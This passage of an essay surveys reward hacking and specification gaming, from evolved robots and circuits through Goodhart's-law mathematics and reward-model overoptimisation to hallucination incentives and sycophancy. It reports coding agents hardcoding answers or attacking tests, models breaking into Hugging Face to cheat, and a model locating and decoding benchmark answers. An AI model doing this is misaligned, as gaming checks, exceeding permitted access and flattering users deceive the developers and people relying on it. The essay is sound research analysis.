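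The catalogues also disagree about how to classify the same behaviour. Researchers preparing a six-legged robot to cope with damage searched for its fastest gait under every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed it could not walk with all six feet in the air, but in simulation it rolled onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, whereas Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit. As with Move 37, the label depends on what the researchers wanted.

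Retelling changes the stories too. Boing Boing, recommending Krakovna's list as "incredibly fun-to-read", describes a system that sees alternating pictures of poisonous and harmless mushrooms and learns that every odd-numbered one is poisonous. The list itself also mentions images. Lehman and colleagues, who include the three people who ran the experiment, give a different account. The experimenters evolved neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which foods were safe, by eating them and being rewarded or punished. They changed which foods were poisonous in every generation, so that evolution could not build in the answer, but they always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved with almost no connections. These ignored the food and reversed whatever had just earned a reward, eating one item and refusing the next. The networks did game the objective, but the task they avoided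 was learning from experience which foods were safe, not recognising mushrooms.

The stories only partly support the usual case for a long list, which is that after fifty examples it sounds less convincing to say that somebody could simply have closed the loophole. Most of the researchers did close the loophole once they had found it, and presenting food and poison in random order was enough to fix the feeding experiment. Others had to try several times, as Ofria did, or gave up. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, evolution produced an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

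### Simulators and the real world

A real robot can't slide along on a force that exists only because of a programming error, so we may learn little from a list full of such errors about systems that people use. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the physics, not the bug itself. The designer of their traffic system might likewise assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes, when a sufficiently clever agent could find one.

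Their traffic system is imaginary, but the catalogues include a real example of the same problem, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002. They tried to use an evolutionary algorithm to wire transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, without the capacitors that would normally set the timing. Circuits were scored on whether they produced any output, how close its frequency was to 25 kHz, and how steady it was over a sample of two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio, using the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had assumed that a signal steady enough to score well would come from the circuit itself.

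The objection still has some force, because an agent in a simulator can easily make millions of attempts, unlike a robot or a traffic system, and so is much more likely to find rare flaws by accident. This matters less for an agent that already knows how software tends to fail. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat. In that case, the designers' false assumption was about the security of real computers.

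### What has returned in language models

Of the earlier tricks, GenProg's most closely resemble later ones. Language-model agents that write code also have to pass tests, and Rogero lists agents that wrote the expected answers into their programs or attacked the tests. GenProg made random changes and kept the ones that scored well, while some of OpenAI's models described the trick in their reasoning before using it. One model's reasoning included the idea that it could make a checking function "always return true".

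Recent models have also exploited loops and misleading appearances, at least in small tests. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one tile. They also tested models in a garden where an agent can earn reward by making tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of visible reward in the garden but only 3.4 on the hidden measure of real watering. The prompts didn't mention the purpose of the task, so part of that gap may be due to misunderstanding.

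Reward models still favour the wrong things. OpenAI built one to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located the answers online and decoded them. As with Ofria's organisms, this depended on telling a test apart from ordinary use, but the organisms' behaviour hid an ability, whereas the model's behaviour would make it appear to have one.

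Agents that work with text and code have no simulated bodies, so they have no direct equivalent of exploits such as falling towers and sliding legs. Rogero's survey also contains no case of a language-model agent exploiting a learned world model, probably because these agents mostly practise on real software. That could change, because researchers increasingly train agents inside learned simulators, as Dharna and colleagues point out.

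## When does optimising a proxy stop serving the real goal?

Most of the researchers in the catalogues repaired a proxy after watching an agent game it. A proxy that no agent can game would not need repairs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when such a proxy exists.

Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, possibly with an element of chance, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

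J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

so that moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a higher score can never mean a worse outcome.

### A robot and three rooms

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 point each. This proxy is unhackable, meaning that a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. Any increase in the score adds at least 1 point of value, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is a clean kitchen, also worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these results at 1 and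 2.

Treating unequal rooms as equal can be safe too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room as 1 never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, by 2 to 1, when they are worth only 2.5.

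These safe cases exist only because the robot has eight options, one for each set of rooms. Suppose instead that it cleans each room with some probability, which training adjusts. If it cleans each room half the time, its average score under the first proxy, which ignores only the kitchen, is 1, and its true value is 1.5. If training then raises the attic's probability to 60% and lowers the kitchen's to 30%, the score rises to 1.1 but the true value falls to 1.4, so the proxy is now hackable.

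Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment they consider, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, unless the proxy ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The result applies when the agent's options include all the small variations around some policy. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward increases in a fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help, because small variations exist among those policies as well.

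The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. To find an unhackable proxy for such a set, start with the true reward and gradually change it towards one that reverses the ranking of two policies. Just before the ranking reverses, the two policies tie. The reward at that point is unhackable because it has a tie where the true reward ranks one policy higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because with only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally.

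The definition is very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never make the damaging change. Skalse and colleagues note that it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. Under their definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the base policy.

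If the base policy cleans each room half the time, at random, its true value is 1.5. A proxy that rewards only attic cleaning has a correlation of 0.58 with the true value, but a robot that then cleans only the attic achieves a true value of just 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom has a correlation of 0.82, and the robot that maximises it achieves a true value of at least 2. The second proxy is safe by this definition, although it fails Skalse and colleagues' test once the robot can vary its probabilities. The weaker definition seems more useful for most purposes, because a designer mainly wants to know whether optimising will leave things worse than before.

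### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that correctly reward some of the attributes a person values in the world but omit the others. A shared resource limits how much of all these attributes the world can have.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

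Suppose the system starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. With invented starting numbers, optimisation goes through these stages:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

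At first, raising the proxy score also raises the true value, because revenue and engagement were too low. The true value peaks when the proxy score reaches 10 and then declines. The last step is the worst, raising the proxy score by 0.14 while lowering the true value by 1.86.

The omitted attributes fall because they use resources without raising the proxy score. As long as any diversity is left, the system can score higher by shifting some resources from diversity to revenue, so the proxy can't be at its maximum while any diversity is left. The teacher in the multitask model also neglected what the school didn't measure, but she stopped adding drills when they became too tiring, a limit the recommender doesn't have.

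Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the resource limit prevents gains in one attribute from making up for unlimited losses in another. Their result applies when optimisation continues to the limit and the attributes compete for the resource. If content diversity did not reduce revenue, the system would have no incentive to remove it.

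A proxy that leaves nothing out can still do great harm through one small error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a final goal and an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a step towards the final one. Suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can get any more. That averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy's only error is to add a reward of 5 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent gets about 50 times as much proxy reward by staying there forever as by pursuing the final goal.

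### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law separates four ways in which selecting for a proxy can fail.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

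Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it correlates with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a reward model trained on examples in which the longer answer was always better. A language model optimised against it may write answers far longer than any in those examples, past the point where extra length improves them.

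In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, so length may predict quality, but padding a poor answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the proxy for their own ends, like the rat catchers in Hanoi who cut off tails and let the rats go.

### How much of a high score is error

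The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let a proxy score U be the true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the expected value of a candidate with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u/2

The value and the error have identical distributions, so given only their sum, each accounts for half of it on average. Gao and colleagues show that when the variances differ, the value's share is Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]. If the error has three times the value's variance, that share falls to a quarter.

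If you pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 such candidates, it will score about 4.6 on average and be worth about 2.3. Someone who could see the true values would get a candidate worth about 3.2. The winner is worth less than its score suggests, but it is still much better than a random candidate, and picking from a larger pool would do better still. Regressional Goodhart reduces the benefit of optimisation but never reverses it. *Embedded Agency* remarks that it seems the easiest form to beat, because you can "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. Halving corrects the overestimate but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the same one wins.

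Optimising a proxy can stop serving the real goal if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. If a proxy score is the sum of a normally distributed true value and a heavy-tailed error, a huge score almost certainly comes from a huge error, because a huge true value is much less likely.

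For example, the value could stay as before while the error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve.

| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, a score of 3 is good evidence of real value, but a score of 100 is almost worthless as evidence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, selecting for high scores under these conditions does no better than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They too prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

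Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x and Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The idea is that the reward model is reasonably accurate for ordinary answers, so a model that stays close to its original behaviour cannot exploit it much.

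Suppose, however, that the reward model overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. Training that makes such answers appear once in 100 raises the average score by about 10 but adds only 0.08 units of KL divergence. If the reward model overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points, the same gain requires only about 0.00015 units. The trained model would score very well, though it would seem almost unchanged and its answers would be no better on average. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, raising the average error by 10 would require at least 50 units, so the KL penalty would work.

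Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored thousands of texts, some written by a language model and some made of random tokens, and searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The search found only small gains, and exploiting them would have required a large divergence. The researchers could not search every possible string, so rare extreme errors may still exist.

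Kwa and colleagues also prove that, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues had found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because the errors depend on the true value. In their example, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes random errors on ordinary ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, so it seems unbiased. But if the errors on ordinary answers have a variance of 4, then among answers that score 3, ordinary ones outnumber very good ones by about ten to one. The imbalance grows at higher scores, so even very strong selection for a high score ends up with an ordinary answer.

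### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because people would have to judge a great many answers at every stage of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, the "gold" scores, as the truth. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

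They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

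R is the gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how soon over-optimisation reverses the rise. Both α and β depend on the reward model, and their values are not comparable between the two methods.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the chosen answers are no better than the model's first attempts, and beyond that they are worse. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly with n that reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Nobody using this proxy would reach the peak. With β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers.

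For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models could be optimised further before results got worse. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model five times larger gained less from the optimisation, but its performance peaked at almost the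 same distance.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy could not have produced these curves, because the true value would have kept rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation led to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues' suggestion is compatible with this, because a reward model might be most wrong about strange answers that are also bad.

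These measurements come from GPT-3 models in an artificial setting. The gold model does not capture cases in which people misjudge an answer, as they did with the simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues also thought their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it. Some of the coding agents in Rogero's survey attacked the tests they had to pass, so they seem capable of it.

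### What later work confirms and revises

Over-optimisation, at least as judged by GPT-4, also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

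Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The K part matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured, since √K is their d. The log M part arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If the answers' true values follow a normal distribution, the best of N answers exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with N. Once K exceeds log M, the data provide no further guidance, and more optimisation can only exploit the proxy's errors.

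The rule implies that extra data helps little. If one answer in 1,000 is relevant to a given question, the exact version of the bound allows a gain of 3.6 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7 with 30 million. Each doubling of the data raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons contained no noise, the square root of log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score, far more than a straight line in M. For the smallest proxy, it fit hardly better than log M. They measured only the height of the peak, so their results give little evidence about the decline beyond it. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training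 a language model against the proxy.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from current coding agents. The agents write large programs and can run visible tests of each feature, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. If gaming were merely a sign of too little search, Zhao and colleagues expected the gap between the two pass rates to close as the agents kept revising their programs. It did not close, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. This differs from the decline Gao and colleagues measured, because a gap can widen while performance on the hidden tests is still improving. A gap can also appear without gaming, if an agent honestly tries to combine the features and fails.

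### Stopping in time

If the true value rises before it falls, moderate optimisation of a decent proxy is better than none. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues estimated how often this fall happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They generated many small environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards and proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. As optimisation pressure increased, the true reward ended up below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, optimising the proxy as hard as possible did at least as well as stopping at any earlier point tested.

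That percentage applies only to their random environments. Alexander Pan and others, whose study Skalse and colleagues cite, built flawed proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. We can't infer from either figure how often a carefully designed reward fails, but both show that a hackable proxy often causes no decline.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically, illustrated here with an invented example. A robot can divide its day between cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen. A full day in the attic has a true value of 1 and a full day in the kitchen has a true value of 2, but the proxy swaps these values. The robot starts out idle, and training always changes its schedule in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two minutes in the attic for every minute in the kitchen. Both rooms get cleaner, so the true value rises too. When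 the day is full, the robot spends two-thirds of it in the attic, the proxy is 1.67 and the true value is 1.33.

The robot can raise the proxy further only by taking time from the kitchen, so it ends up in the attic all day, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of 1. The proxy was equally wrong from the start, but the error did no harm until the robot reached a limit and had to give up time in one room to spend more in the other. The recommender's diversity disappeared for the same reason.

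Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping early can avoid the decline if the designer knows the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Even in the worst case, a step raises the true reward if this angle plus the angle between the step and the proxy is less than 90°. In the example, the proxy and the true reward are 37° apart. While the day still has free time, each step points along the proxy, so the total is 37° and training can continue. Once the day is full, the step is 72° from the proxy, so the total is 109° and training should stop.

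If the proxy had been right, however, stopping when the day was full would have given the owner 1.67 instead of 2. The method also requires an estimate of the angle, and a designer who could not write down the true reward may have little idea what the angle is. An overestimate would stop training too soon, and an underestimate could let training continue until the true reward starts to fall.

Language-model developers use the KL penalty for a similar purpose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They could locate the peak because they had the gold scores. A developer who sees only the proxy score will see it rise both before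 and after the peak, and needs fresh human judgements or a held-out test to decide when to stop.

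## Do language models guess passwords?

Developers often judge a language model by the share of questions it answers correctly. This method gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which is how the teacher in Yudkowsky's classroom awarded gold stars. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, compares models that hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, to students who bluff in exams. The paper reports a test in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

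### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a pretrained model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on facts like birthdays will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text.

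Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. Even a poor guess scores better on average than "I don't know", as it did for the pupil. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that response less credit than an answer with factual errors.

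An expanded version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show scores calculated from the published results with penalties for wrong answers.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Score per 100 questions, losing 1 per error | Score per 100 questions, losing 3 per error |
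|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes almost four times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%. So it had scored lower before because it left more questions unanswered, not because it knew less.

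Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores shape language models because developers use them to choose data, methods and models. This indirect influence is plausible, but the paper shows only that benchmarks favour guessers, not that they made any particular model guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence that rewards affect models' behaviour. It reports that adding a moderate reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

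### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p therefore expects to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than t/(1 − t), which happens exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) At that price, the pupil choosing among three equally likely phrases would expect ⅓ − ⅔ × 3, a loss of 1⅔ stars, and should stay silent. A teacher who only wanted to stop this pupil could charge anything over half a star.

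An equivalent scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Exams for humans have long penalised errors. The new part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty in mainstream benchmarks. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some scoring rule, and developers could argue endlessly about which rule is fair. The right penalty also depends on the use, because inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

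The *Nature* version tested four models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Without stated penalties, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

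The same experiment weakens the idea that models guess only because guessing improves their scores. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard they scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that several frontier models almost never abstained even under extreme penalties. A rational test-taker who knew the scoring rule and its own chances of being right would have abstained more often.

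*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether 12 versions of small open models applied a stated confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models sometimes declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with applying the threshold if their confidence stayed the same.

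Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right. A model told 80%, for example, should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. They seem to have responded to the phrase "I abstain" rather than the rule, so abstention had become something like a password. These were small models, but the frontier models in the *Nature* test did respond to the threshold, though too weakly.

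Some models may also have no usable signal of when they are right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the confidence that Google's Gemma 3 27B stated on SimpleQA separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did a little better, at 0.62. Software outside the model could compare such a measure with the threshold. Moon found that this method worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when the measure was calibrated on the same kind of questions. At 0.75, when Moon calibrated the measure on one set of questions and used it on another, the method did worse than offering "I abstain" as an option.

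Error penalties had spread by late 2026, mainly to specialised tests. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the company Artificial Analysis, released AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic reported a similar "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6. Subtracting one point per error makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, which is too low for many uses. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, subtracts 4 points per error, so guessing is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. Unlike Kalai and colleagues, the researchers don't tell the systems about the penalty, because they want to measure how the products behave in ordinary use.

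Rates of wrong answers have also fallen. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, when it does not give a right answer. The lowest rate in its spring 2026 table was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. In a later table, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. The later table uses a revised test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and neither shows that new scoring caused the improvement. A model could reach 0% by refusing every question, which is why the net score matters.

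Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the benchmarks on which developers already compete, rather than add more specialised ones. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on 30% of their questions. If he is right, developers would still have a commercial reason to prefer models that guess, even if benchmarks stopped rewarding guesses. A model could instead say that it isn't sure and give its best guess, as a commenter suggested for the pupil. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstain don't cover such an answer.

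### Definitions without use

A model can also give the right answer without the understanding that the answer would show in a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after the fake villages of Russian legend. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

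Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define and write haiku incorrectly, so one good question can expose the mistake. They use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that a person could answer correctly only if they had the right concept. If a model can pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong, an exam designed for people does not measure the model's understanding.

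"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept, then had to judge whether examples fitted it, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

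When judging examples, the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, far more than their definitions would suggest. The paper reports this as a rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1. When the keystone also included several correctly judged examples, the models were only slightly more reliable on further ones.

The researchers also showed models their own examples and asked whether the examples fitted the concept. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o disagreed with itself at a rate of 0.64, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, disagreed with itself almost as rarely as o3-mini but applied concepts about as badly as the other models.

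A second, automatic test had each model write new questions, answer them and grade its own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the resulting doubled rate of 0.62 as a lower bound. In one example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then does not agree with its own answer when grading it. The test counts this as a failure of understanding, although it could also be a grading slip.

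The argument depends on the claim that people do not fail in this way, and there is good reason to doubt it. Feynman's students in Brazil could state the rule for polarised light but could not find an example of it outside the window. Mancoridis and colleagues defend the claim with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they don't report giving people the same test. Some people would surely define "Pareto optimal" from memory and then misapply it. If so, the models' behaviour is a familiar human failure that may be more common in models, and a correct definition is weak evidence that either a person or a model understands the concept.

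Some failures may have other causes. Language models process text in chunks instead of letters or sounds, and Kalai and colleagues blame this for errors in counting letters. A model might know what a rhyme is and still be bad at detecting one, as a deaf person might be. This could explain some of the literary results but not those in game theory. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are not good estimates for models in use in late 2026.

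### Learning the judge

Language models trained on human ratings can learn to please the rater, much as Yudkowsky's pupil studied the teacher instead of the plate. One result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

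In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

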